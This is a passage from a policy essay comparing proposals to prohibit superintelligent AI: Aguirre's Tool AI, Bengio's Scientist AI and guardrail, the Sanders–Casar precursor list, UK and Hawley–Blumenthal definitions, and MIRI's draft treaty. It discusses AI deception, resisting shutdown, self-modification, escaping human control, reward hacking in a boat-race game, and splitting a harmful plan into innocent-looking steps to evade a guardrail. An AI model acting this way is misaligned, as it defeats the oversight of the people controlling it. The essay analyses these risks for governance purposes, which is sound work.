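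Relying on the margin also means assuming that the danger lies in one direction, toward superintelligence. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) doubt that there will be a definite "AGI moment". AI already surpasses everyone at Go but remains weak at other tasks, and they expect risks to rise steadily as particular abilities improve, such as hacking and persuasion. A limit well below superintelligence would prevent superintelligence but could still permit a system that is exceptionally good at hacking into power stations. A government would need other rules for dangerous specialised systems.

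### Aguirre's three properties

The technical case for singling out superintelligence depends on whether developers can build useful AI in a different form. Aguirre thinks that they can. He describes AI by three properties:

- Autonomy is the ability to act without a person's input or oversight.
- Generality is the breadth of tasks that a system can handle, including new ones.
- Intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks.

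He argues that the worst risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, as only humans currently do. Such a system could replace a person entirely, because it could decide what needs doing, do it well, then move on to something else. He therefore reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and reserves "full" AGI for systems that match or exceed top human experts at essentially all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence goes beyond what even large groups of experts can do together.

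AI that keeps at least one of the properties low, or comes with a guarantee that people can control it, is what he calls Tool AI. His examples show how much this would leave:

| System | Autonomous | General | Highly capable | Treatment in Aguirre's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction-bidding bot | Yes | No | No | Light rules |
| Self-driving car | Yes | No | At driving | Existing regulation, no added liability |
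| Limited personal assistant | Yes | Yes | No | Lower liability |
| Expert system that only answers questions | No | Yes | Yes | Ordinary liability for fault |
| Full AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strict liability, and a licence only with safety guarantees |
| Superintelligence | Yes | Yes | Far beyond human experts | Prohibition |

In a hospital, for example, one tool could look for tumours in scans, another could answer doctors' questions about any disease, and a third could schedule nurses' shifts. Aguirre would allow all three. He would allow a single system to diagnose patients, manage clinical trials and direct staff on its own, at the level of the hospital's best specialists, only if its makers first proved that people could control it.

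Aguirre says that prohibited work needs the crispest possible definition, so he bases the outright ban on superintelligence on hard limits on computing power rather than on the three properties. He uses the properties mainly to decide who bears liability and who needs a licence. Under strict liability, a developer must pay for the harm its system causes even if it took reasonable care. Aguirre would add personal criminal liability in some cases and let judges halt plainly dangerous work. He hopes that companies will then decline to build full AGI until they can make it trustworthy. Using the properties to assign liability is sensible, because a court can judge a finished system's autonomy and generality more easily than an inspector can predict them. But liability only deters a company that expects to be around to pay, and a developer that loses control of a superhuman system may never face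 a lawsuit.

The properties are also matters of degree, and they don't always vary independently. Driving is a narrow task, yet Aguirre observes that a car needs a good deal of general knowledge to drive reliably enough for public roads. For example, a plastic bag and a dog can look alike to a camera, but the dog is the one likely to run back into the road. The drug agent in the earlier example also has a narrow task but broad skills. An official would call it narrow when judging what it is allowed to do, but general when judging the model inside it.

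The scheme would also miss some dangerous tools. Aguirre suggests stricter treatment for an AI that is expert in virology, even if it is narrow and only answers questions. He compares tools in general to a chainsaw, which is dangerous in careless hands but lacks the inherent dangers of a pet tiger.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio and his co-authors propose a more specific alternative called Scientist AI, a system that predicts and explains but does not pursue goals. Like Aguirre, they think that loss of control requires three properties, though theirs are slightly different: intelligence, affordances (the actions open to an agent) and goal-directedness (favouring some outcomes over others). A brilliant person who is completely paralysed and cannot communicate has intelligence and goals but no affordances. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, with very limited affordances and, if the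 design works, no goals.

A system can acquire goals through its training. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories. It has no preference between categories if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but it gains one if its developers count one category twice as heavily as the other. Similarly, a language model that has only learned to predict text is not goal-directed, but developers usually make it so by then training it to follow instructions and earn high ratings.

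Scientist AI has two parts. The first, a world model, proposes theories that could explain the available data. It weights each theory T, given data D, by how well the theory fits and how short it is:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) · 2^(−L(T)),

where L(T) is the theory's length in bits. Each additional bit halves the theory's starting weight, so a complicated theory has to explain the data much better than a simple one to compete. The second part, an inference machine, takes a question X and a possible answer Y and averages the predictions of all the theories:

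P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) · P(T | D).

Suppose two theories explain the trial data for a new drug equally well. The simpler theory gives the drug a 1 per cent chance of damaging the liver. The other, which is one bit longer, gives it a 60 per cent chance. Their weights are two thirds and one third, so the inference machine gives a risk of about 21 per cent. An ordinary neural network might have settled on the simpler theory and given a risk of 1 per cent, a difference that would matter to a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug.

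The inference machine can't go through every possible theory, so Bengio and colleagues want to train a neural network to approximate the answer. They expect more computing power to bring the network closer to the single correct probability, making it safer as well as more accurate. They also want it to keep no memory between questions and to answer as if its predictions had no effect on the world. Otherwise, a forecast that a bank will fail could cause a run that makes the bank fail.

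This is still a research plan. The paper acknowledges that researchers have tried the necessary methods only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than frontier models. The version planned for the near term is a safety filter made by fine-tuning an existing frontier model, so it would depend on some of the general AI research that a wide moratorium might stop.

Bengio and colleagues don't draft a law, but their distinction would fairly clearly allow a company to build a predictor with very broad knowledge, if the company trained it only to estimate probabilities. It would also allow narrow agents, such as one that operates the robots in a drug laboratory, as long as their knowledge and actions were limited enough. It would prohibit superhuman general-purpose agents until someone had found a way to make them safe by design.

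This test sorts some of the six projects better than a test of general capability did. Interpretability could continue, and so could a narrow version of the drug agent. The official would closely examine the mathematics project, because it rewards a model for success, and the long-memory project, because an agent needs some lasting record of its goal to pursue it. An inspector could see these features in advance, which counts against the claim that dangerous research can't be identified beforehand. The efficient attention method would remain a problem, since it would help a predictor and an agent equally.

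But the 2025 statement, which Bengio signed, does not make this distinction. It defines superintelligence by performance on cognitive tasks and doesn't mention agency. A Scientist AI that could out-think everyone about essentially everything might therefore count as superintelligence, even if it only reported probabilities. One intended use of Scientist AI is to help people build superintelligent AI more safely. A legislature that wanted to encourage this research would have to exempt it or add agency to the definition.

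### Turning a tool into an agent

The main objection to Tool AI is that a tool can become an agent without any change to the model. A programmer can write a loop that gives the model a goal and prompts it for the next step a competent agent would take. Other software carries out that step, for example by sending an email or running a program. The loop then adds the result to the next prompt.

This works even if the model only gives probabilities. The program can list a thousand possible actions, use the model to estimate how likely each is to achieve the goal, and carry out the one with the highest probability. The whole system then behaves as if it has preferences, although the model still has none of its own.

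Proponents of these alternatives accept this. Bengio and colleagues describe almost exactly such a loop and warn that a user could create an agent this way deliberately or by accident. Aguirre says it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. If AI reaches human-level agency, he sees a 90 per cent chance that it will do so through existing models combined with techniques developers already know, and only a 5 per cent chance that it will do so through new discoveries.

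Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) challenges the distinction by arguing that even superintelligent models are tools, because they have no purposes except those that people build into them. But a system can do harm with a purpose that people gave it. The essay itself describes an AI that learned to collect points in a boat-racing game by going in circles and never finished the race. For a moratorium, it is more useful to ask whether a system keeps acting without anyone's approval than whether its goals are its own.

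Bengio and colleagues respond to the loop objection by proposing a guardrail. A separate instance of Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a question, an answer or a proposed action leads to harm, and the system would refuse if it exceeded a threshold. Aguirre suggests models with little ability to plan ahead, or models that avoid questions about what to do.

A guardrail could stop careless users and perhaps many malicious ones, but its threshold would have to be very strict. If a service approved a million actions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, it would on average cause one such harm every day. A harmful plan can also consist of steps that look innocent, such as renting a warehouse, buying fertiliser and hiring a van. Someone with a copy of the model's weights could also run it without the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues therefore also call for security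 around the system, legislation and international treaties.

They add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. This is reasonable, since a weak chess player can't reliably spot a grandmaster's trap. But a guardrail for a nearly superintelligent agent would then have to be nearly superintelligent itself. Its developers would need to advance prediction as far as others had advanced agency, and anyone who stole the predictor could turn it into an agent by running it in a loop.

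A better reply is that running a predictor in a loop does not automatically make it a good agent. Aguirre calculates that a 20-step task requires about 97 per cent reliability at each step to succeed just over half the time (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54). At 90 per cent, it would succeed only about 12 per cent of the time. Companies put a lot of effort into training models to act over long tasks. If a rule prohibited that training, a general predictor run in a loop could be unreliable enough to be much less dangerous, while a doctor could still ask the predictor about a patient.

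That protection would shrink as predictors improved. At 99 per cent reliability on each step, the same 20-step task would succeed about 82 per cent of the time, whether the improvement came from training the model to act or from a better understanding of the world. A legislature could also make it a crime to put a powerful predictor in an unsupervised loop, much as the law may allow a rifle but forbid its owner to convert it into a machine gun. This would deter most companies. But supporters of a superintelligence ban fear that a country would not survive even one illegal superintelligence, whereas it can survive a few illegal machine guns. If they are right, the law would also have to limit how capable predictors become, even if their developers never meant them to act.

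## How bills in Washington and London define what they prohibit

If anyone can turn a predictor into an agent with a short program, a ban can cover systems that are easy to convert as well as those that are already dangerous. Sanders and Casar took this approach in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on 3 September 2026. The summary they published covers both systems that perform at the forbidden level and systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such performance. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

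How much this adds depends on who must be able to make the modification easily. A programmer can write the loop in an afternoon. Switching off a filter that refuses requests about hacking is easy for the company that runs it and for a thief who has copied the weights, but impossible for most customers. Another three months of training on 100,000 chips is easy for only a handful of companies, but those are the companies the sponsors worry about. If the standard is what the developer can easily do with its resources, the ban could cover a model simply because its developer could afford to train a better version.

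Sanders and Casar introduced the finished bill on 23 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The bill is named for its ban on superintelligence, but its ban on any system with a listed "precursor" trait would affect far more of today's AI.

### From "match or exceed" to "exceeds"

The sponsors described superintelligence differently when they announced the bill and when they introduced it. The summary of 3 September describes it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Their press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, describes it as AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times based on an advance copy of the bill, also uses "exceeds".

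The change matters most for AGI. AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks also matches them across a broad range, so the first wording made every AGI a superintelligence. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day the summary came out, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra could be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios. If Astra is AGI, the summary's definition covered it. The sponsors may not have intended this, because their announcement that day, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". Under the wording of 23 September, AI that only equals people is not a superintelligence.

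However, AI would not have to surpass people by much to be covered. Suppose a court divides human thought into 100 domains. System A equals people in 90 of them and beats them in the other ten. System B narrowly beats people in 51 and is useless in the other 49. The earlier wording covers both, but the later wording covers only B, even though A could take over far more of what people do. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* would cover neither, because it applies only to AI that significantly outperforms everyone at essentially everything.

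Neither of the sponsors' descriptions specifies which humans the AI should be compared with. A current frontier model can correctly answer more questions about law, medicine and chemistry than the median adult and can translate between more languages, so it might already exceed the median adult in most domains. Exceeding the best specialist in each domain would be much harder. The choice between these two standards could matter more than the choice between "match" and "exceed".

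Both descriptions also have an alternative test, which covers AI capable of disempowering humanity. The summary gives "overthrowing or undermining" the US government as an example, but the later release mentions only overthrowing it. Dropping "undermining" is sensible, because a network of fake accounts that persuades people not to pay their taxes might undermine a government without coming close to overthrowing it.

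### What counts as a precursor

Even if AGI is not a superintelligence under the bill, the ban on precursors would almost certainly cover it. One precursor is the capacity to automate AI research, and an AGI could presumably do much of that research.

The bill lists six precursor characteristics. Reason and Roll Call describe five of them between them:

- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
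- circumventing restrictions to hack into computers
- giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which means making it easier than it would be without the AI
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The sixth may be the ability to subvert shutdown commands. The sponsors' announcement of 3 September includes it in the ban, and according to their summary, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise its removal.

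The name "precursor" fits some of these better than others. AI that automates research or modifies itself could help produce a superintelligence. Deception and resistance to shutdown are more like warning signs, because they would make a superintelligence harder to control. A model that helps design weapons, such as a nerve agent for a terrorist, is dangerous today but may have nothing to do with superintelligence.

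This matters because the general test that Reason quotes defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. If a court treats the six listed traits as the only precursors, that phrase adds little, and developers have a list they can check. If the six are only examples, the general test could also cover unlisted traits, such as a longer memory or better reasoning. Anyone who thinks superintelligence will come from improving general AI would have to accept that almost any improvement could lead to it.

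The word "could" doesn't set a minimum probability either, so it can cover very unlikely outcomes. Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the 2025 statement is much narrower, because it requires a "substantial chance" of directly causing superintelligence. American courts can narrow a phrase like "could lead to", because they often interpret a general term that accompanies a list as covering only things similar to those on the list. But the relevant similarity is unclear here. Hacking and nerve agents suggest that the common feature is danger, while automated research suggests that it is a contribution to better AI.

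Some of the traits would also be too broad without qualifiers. A poker program deceives humans whenever it bluffs, and an agent that installs a software update has arguably modified its own functions. Roll Call only paraphrases the traits, so the bill itself may narrow them, for example by covering only deception of the people responsible for controlling the system.

Despite these problems, the list is a partial answer to the inseparability argument. The bill bans systems with certain traits, not research that might contribute to them, so the official who had to sort the six projects could leave the attention team alone. The company would break the law only when it put the new attention method into a model with one of the traits. Evaluators can also test for hacking or research ability before anyone has built a superintelligence, so the official doesn't have to predict which project will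 lead to one.

The company still has to predict whether a model will have these traits, because by the time it can test a partly trained model, it may already have developed a forbidden system.

### Who would be breaking the law

Reason reports that the bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy, including internally, a system that displays even one precursor trait. A company therefore couldn't escape the ban by limiting an AI that does research to its own projects.

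The ban on possession could reach well beyond AI companies. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, 50,000 people download them, and a year later somebody shows that the model can hack into hospital computers. All 50,000 now possess a system with a precursor trait, including students who use it only to correct their French. An outside evaluator might also need to possess such a system to test it.

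Funding raises similar questions. An investor who pays for a company's next training run is clearly funding it. A pension fund that buys the company's shares from another investor gives the company no money, but it may help keep the share price high and so make it easier for the company to raise money.

The mental element, which is what a person must have known or intended to be guilty, limits how many of these people would face prison. Reason objects that the bill's criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The student who had never heard about the hospital test would probably not be reckless, but an executive who started the training run after reading a warning from the company's own evaluators might well be.

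There is a good reason to use the lower standard of recklessness. If the law punished only people who intended to build a forbidden system, a company could protect itself by not testing for the forbidden traits, or by telling its engineers not to write down their suspicions. A recklessness standard makes this deliberate ignorance less useful. But it also makes the definitions more important, because a researcher can't judge the risk of breaking the law without knowing what the law covers. Whether a court would find the bill too vague to enforce is a separate constitutional question.

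A person could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving a company or taking away its right to do business. The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But people who build a nuclear weapon know that they are building one, while an AI developer might train a model to write better software and then find out during testing that it is also an excellent hacker.

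The sponsors seem to have considered this. In their summary, the new department has two jobs, supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities and supervising the destruction of superintelligence. A developer whose model turned out to be good at hacking could presumably try to remove that ability and keep the rest. But the summary doesn't mention any protection for developers who report themselves. Without such protection, a company that found a precursor trait would have to choose between confessing to a possible crime and hiding the result.

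### What starts and ends the pause

Only the bill's pause on other advanced AI is a moratorium. It would begin immediately, according to the sponsors' release, and last until the new department was running and had rules and a process for reviewing models.

Under this condition, the pause ends once the department issues its rules, whether or not AI has become safe. The condition sets no deadline, so a Congress that refused to fund the department could prolong the pause for years. A president who opposed the pause could instead appoint people who would issue weak rules within weeks.

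A developer would also need to know which AI is "advanced". The summary and the releases don't define the word, and a court might not read it the way an engineer does. With a threshold in training compute, such as 10^25 operations, a developer would know before a training run whether the model counted as advanced, although compute might not follow danger very closely. A developer couldn't know this in advance from the precursor list, because it depends on how the model turns out.

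The sponsors argue in their announcement that the bill would only hold AI companies to their own promises. They quote commitments from Meta to "stop development" and from OpenAI to "halt further development" if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely and they lacked safeguards. These promises suggest that the companies thought they could recognise some dangerous capabilities in time to stop. But a company with such a policy can continue once it has adequate safeguards. Under the bill, a model with a precursor trait would remain illegal until its developer removed the trait, however good the safeguards were.

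### The British test of power

The *UK ASI Draft Bill* similarly combines bans and restrictions. It would prohibit developing superintelligence in the UK, monitor and restrict its precursors, and begin negotiations on an international agreement. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced it as the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill.

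The British bill defines superintelligence by power instead of by comparison with human intelligence. An AI qualifies if it has the capacity to displace or neutralise human authorities. The definition would therefore exclude a machine that surpassed every mathematician, lawyer and poet but had no way of taking control. A machine that could shut down the power grid, forge orders from ministers and keep the army from responding would qualify, even if it wrote poetry badly.

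This approach fits the purpose of a moratorium better than counting the domains in which AI outperforms people, because supporters mostly fear that people will lose control of AI. It also covers a specialised hacking system that could defeat a government, even if that system is far from superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

The US bill's alternative test, on disempowering humanity, works similarly. A system has to meet only one of the two US tests, so the definition also covers AI that surpasses people intellectually but couldn't overthrow anyone. Casar has also described superintelligence in terms of power. Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar* quotes him describing it as AI that "goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off". Taken literally, this doesn't require much intelligence, since a simple computer worm that has spread to ten million machines can be nearly impossible to turn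 off.

Power is hard to test for safely, because evaluators can't let an AI attempt a coup to see whether it succeeds. They can test parts of the problem, such as whether it can break into a copy of a ministry's network or persuade volunteers to follow false instructions. But an AI that passes each of these tests might still fail at a coup, just as someone who can pick locks, drive fast and keep a secret might still fail to rob a bank. If the law requires proof of the whole capacity, regulators will probably act too late, but if it requires success at only a few parts, it will cover much weaker systems.

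Power also depends on the opponent. An AI might be able to neutralise the authorities in a country that runs its police, hospitals and elections on one badly secured network, but not in a country with better security. The same model could therefore count as a superintelligence in one country but not in another, or stop counting as one after a government improved its security. It is reasonable for a definition of danger to depend on a country's defences, but odd for a definition of intelligence to do so.

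The definition would also have to distinguish taking power from receiving it. If a council lets AI decide all appeals against parking fines, the AI has displaced some human authorities without seizing power. Developers would also need to know whether to judge a model by a single copy or by the largest number that anyone could run, because a million cooperating copies might be able to defeat a government that one copy couldn't threaten.

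Sobel is not a minister, so his bill is a private member's bill, and few of those become law without government support. ControlAI presents a domestic ban as only a first step toward an international agreement, and the bill might help that campaign even if it fails.

### A definition for evaluators

A third definition comes from the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, which wouldn't ban anything for being superintelligent. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025. Legisletter's *S. 2938* still listed it in June 2026 as referred to committee.

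The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines superintelligence as a system that has, or could easily be modified to have, all three of these characteristics: it can operate autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and it can potentially modify or improve its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

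Sanders and Casar's first summary used very similar language about matching human performance and easy modification. But under their definition, matching human performance was enough on its own, so it covered systems that are neither autonomous nor able to modify themselves. Even a system like Bengio's Scientist AI, which would only make predictions, could count as a superintelligence. It probably would not under the Hawley–Blumenthal definition, unless someone could easily turn it into an autonomous agent that modifies itself.

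The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would use this definition in a testing programme. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the programme would help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence or escape human control, and would develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. Within 360 days, the responsible secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight.

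Developers would have to take part before deploying advanced AI commercially. Legisletter lists adversarial tests, third-party assessments and fines of at least $1 million for each day of violation. A year-long violation would bring fines of at least $365 million, which would be serious for a start-up but affordable for the largest technology companies. A developer that kept its AI in-house might not have to take part.

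A vague definition does less harm in a testing programme, where evaluators can refine it later, than in a criminal law, where a court could unfairly imprison someone under it. Evaluators who disagree about whether a model counts as superintelligent under S. 2938 can report the disagreement to Congress, but under the Sanders–Casar bill the same disagreement could decide whether someone goes to prison.

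### Three systems

Three systems show how differently these definitions work. The first is a current frontier model, which can answer questions on most subjects, write software and act as an agent. The second is a specialised model that designs proteins, such as an enzyme that breaks down plastic. The third is an agent that does AI research as well as a typical human researcher but has no unusual skill in medicine, law or politics.

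| Test | Current frontier model | Protein-design model | Human-level AI research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US summary, 3 September | Covered if it matches the relevant humans | Not covered | Covered only if it has a broad range of other skills |
| US release, 23 September | Depends on which humans | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| US precursor list | Very probably covered | Possibly covered | Covered |
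| British test of power | Probably not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered by itself |
| Hawley–Blumenthal definition | Arguable | Not covered | Covered only if it has wide enough abilities |

The precursor list is the clearest test of whether the bill covers the frontier model. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI would struggle to argue that its models can't circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. A company might train the public version of such a model to refuse hacking requests. But the bill also covers development and internal deployment, and the company would probably keep the more capable version for its own use.

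The protein-design model is the hardest case for Casar's hope of keeping medical breakthroughs. It has little or no general intelligence, so any test that compares it with people across many domains would allow it. But if it can design a useful enzyme, it may also be able to design a toxin, which might give uplift to biological weapons. The sponsors cite AI's ability to create new viruses as a reason for their bill, so they probably want the weapons trait to cover at least some specialised biology models.

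The protein model's developer could reply that designing toxins could never "lead to" superintelligence. That argument should succeed if every precursor has to meet the general test, but fail if being on the list is enough. The word "uplift" could also help the developer, depending on how much assistance counts as uplift. Biology textbooks help people design weapons a little, and their publishers shouldn't be imprisoned for that, so the law could reasonably require a model to provide much more help than existing books and software.

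The AI research agent shows why the sponsors needed a precursor list. It is not a superintelligence under the 23 September release, because it only equals people, and in just one field. It probably couldn't overthrow a government, but it may be the system most likely to help build an AI that could, particularly if a company runs thousands of copies. The first precursor trait covers it regardless of how many domains human thought has. The British bill might also restrict it as a precursor, even if it doesn't meet that bill's definition of superintelligence.

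### Whether today's models are already illegal

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would outlaw today's frontier models, based on the same trait that brings the research agent under the bill. He cites the sponsors' statements that these models can automate AI research and hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list, and either one would be enough for the ban to apply.

A press release is weak evidence of what a statute means, because people often say that a machine automates a job when it automates only part of it. For many years, engineers have used simple programs to choose a model's training settings, which automates a small part of AI research. If automating a small part were enough, the bill would outlaw software much older than ChatGPT. A court might therefore decide that a system has to automate all, or at least most, of AI research to be covered.

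Casar's statement in the 23 September release supports the narrower reading. He said the bill would halt the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". A coding assistant that helps human researchers doesn't develop AI instead of them. But the bill's text also covers AI that can "greatly accelerate" research, which an assistant can do without replacing anyone.

How great an acceleration is too great? Suppose programming takes 40 per cent of the time in an AI research project, and an assistant makes it five times as fast. If p is the share of the work that the assistant speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

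1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) = 1 / (0.6 + 0.08) ≈ 1.47.

The project goes about 47 per cent faster, even though the programming is five times as fast. If the assistant wrote all the code instantly, the project would still go only about 67 per cent faster, because the other 60 per cent of the work would take as long as before. A court would have to decide whether to measure the programming or the whole project, and then how much counts as "greatly". Schlangen accepts that people could dispute whether even the doubling METR estimated would be enough, so he relies more on "automate".

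The sponsors reply that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, as Casar told reporters. This is true, but it doesn't answer Schlangen's objection, which is about the leading general-purpose models. Every one of those could become illegal while spam filters, programs that find tumours in scans and most protein-design models remained legal.

Sanders and Casar could give a stronger answer by agreeing with him. They argue in their release that today's models are already dangerous, so covering those models is consistent with the bill's purpose. Sanders said that when you are racing toward a cliff, "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal." If they take this position, they should describe the bill as a ban on some existing frontier AI as well as on a future superintelligence. Someone who supports the bill because of its name might not expect it to take away a model they already use.

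Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary. The legislators could move toward one while keeping the precursor list. They could permit a system with a listed trait if its developer had adequate safeguards, or require the developer to remove the trait within a fixed time. Either change would make the bill less like a ban on current models, but it would also make a mistake more likely.

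### Casar's shorter bill

Casar has since suggested a narrower bill. Reason reports that he posted "Ban RSI" on X in early November 2026, referring to recursive self-improvement. In an interview released on 11 November by the podcast *Machine Gods*, he proposed a "skinny bill" on the subject as an important priority for the new Congress and thought it might even win some Republican support.

The broader bill is unlikely to pass soon. When Sanders and Casar introduced it, the Los Angeles Times reported that it had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress, and in November Reason still described it only as a bill Casar had introduced. Like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, it will expire if it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

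A bill on recursive self-improvement alone could leave out weapons design, which is the main reason the protein model might be prohibited. It could also let frontier models continue to answer questions and diagnose diseases, provided that companies didn't use them to build the models' successors. It wouldn't need to define superintelligence.

Casar's proposed ban would still need a definition of recursive self-improvement. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the broader bill, but according to Reason, that bill uses the term only once and never defines it. Casar also has to decide whether he wants a ban or a moratorium. His post called for a ban, but in the interview he spoke of not letting the process continue "unabated" until "we have better control on the situation", which could mean a temporary limit.

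The shorter bill could include the broader bill's ban on systems that automate or greatly accelerate AI research. That would cover the human-level research agent, but it would also revive the argument about coding assistants. A model that is good at programming will generally be able to help AI researchers too, whether or not its developer lets them use it. If the shorter bill bans the ability, it may ban today's coding models. If it bans only the use of that ability to develop new AI, customers could keep the models, but inspectors would have to find out what companies do with them internally.

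Another option is to require a person to approve the AI's research. This would fit Tegmark's argument that self-improvement has remained slow because humans have always been involved in it. But the law would have to specify how much that person must understand. Someone who has to approve 400 experiments in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each one. The company could show an inspector 400 signatures even though the AI had made all the important decisions.

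Approval would be more meaningful for large training runs, since a company starts far fewer of those than small experiments. A person could spend weeks examining how much of each new model an AI had designed, what the designers expected it to do and whether anyone understood the changes. But AI could still run thousands of experiments between approvals and discover a method that made the next model much more powerful. The reviewer would then have to judge that model before it was trained, from plans that another AI had largely written.

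## The case for stopping frontier research as a whole

A reviewer who can't follow the plans for a training run can refuse to approve it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to refuse every time. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and Soares is its president. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. *Resources for Chapter 13*, on the book's website, calls for a long global ban on advanced AI development.

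Yudkowsky and Soares accept the main premise of the inseparability argument, that nobody can tell beforehand which work will lead to superintelligence. They would stop all frontier research, while Ball would wait until people have developed more specific concepts from experience.

### Why a limit on chips would not last

Yudkowsky and Soares think that controlling the specialised chips that frontier training needs, without restricting research, would work only for a while. In *Why a research ban?*, they point to a single 2017 paper describing an algorithm, now known as the transformer, that made it practical to train useful language models on specialised commercial hardware. Another such discovery might let people train a dangerous system on hardware that anyone can buy.

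Small improvements could have the same effect more slowly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from MIRI's technical governance team, cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The treaty would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, without monitoring. To keep pace with better algorithms, that limit would have to fall at the same rate, to about a fifth of one chip after four years (16/3^4 ≈ 0.2). That is within the range of most home computers, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty puts at between a tenth and a third of an H100. The MIRI team has since suggested that the factor might be as high as 60, in which case the limit would reach home computers in about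 a year.

Scher and colleagues don't want governments to monitor home computers, and they doubt that governments could. They propose stopping the research that would make such monitoring necessary. The book's website gives "By acting soon" as the answer to how anyone could stop everyone without installing spyware on every computer.

Supporters of a broad halt also worry that algorithms could improve suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A method outside deep learning might need far less computation than any of today's methods.

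### What the draft treaty would stop

The draft treaty starts as an agreement between the United States and China, which other countries could join. Article I forbids its parties to develop superintelligence. Because nobody knows when further progress would produce it, the article also forbids activities that "materially advance" toward it.

Article II defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human cognitive performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No evaluator could safely test whether a system meets that definition, but the treaty seldom depends on it. Officials would assume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove what the developer intended or predict what the model would become. They would treat a company that used 2 × 10^24 operations to train a translation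 model the same as one that had announced a superintelligence project.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run of up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Advance report, approved methods only, written consent from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training run above 10^24 operations | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 operations | Ban |
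| Cluster larger than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Declared and monitored facilities only |

These limits are well below the frontier. The 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would need twelve times the maximum. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, used about three times the maximum, and by then developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the maximum. People could keep using those models, since nobody can recall weights that are already public, but the limit on further training would keep developers from improving them much. A small group training on 16 H100s could reach the lower limit of 10^22 operations unnoticed in about a week, but would need two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24.

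An international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, could exempt particular activities from the treaty's restrictions, including the ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The treaty's examples are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

Limits on training would not stop someone from inventing a better algorithm, so Article VIII restricts research too. It lists four kinds:

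- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its capability toward superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation needed to build it
- training methods that would allow superintelligence to emerge outside monitored facilities, or that evade the limits
- advances in making AI-relevant chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

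The agency would class restricted research as either controlled, meaning that governments monitor it, or prohibited. Nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. Article VIII explicitly permits work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will to stop frontier research does not exist. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they aren't policy experts and may have made foolish mistakes. MIRI's staff also support much weaker measures as first steps. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post on the MIRI team's blog, welcomes the bill although it bans nothing, and says it should also cover training and internal use.

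### Who could move the limits

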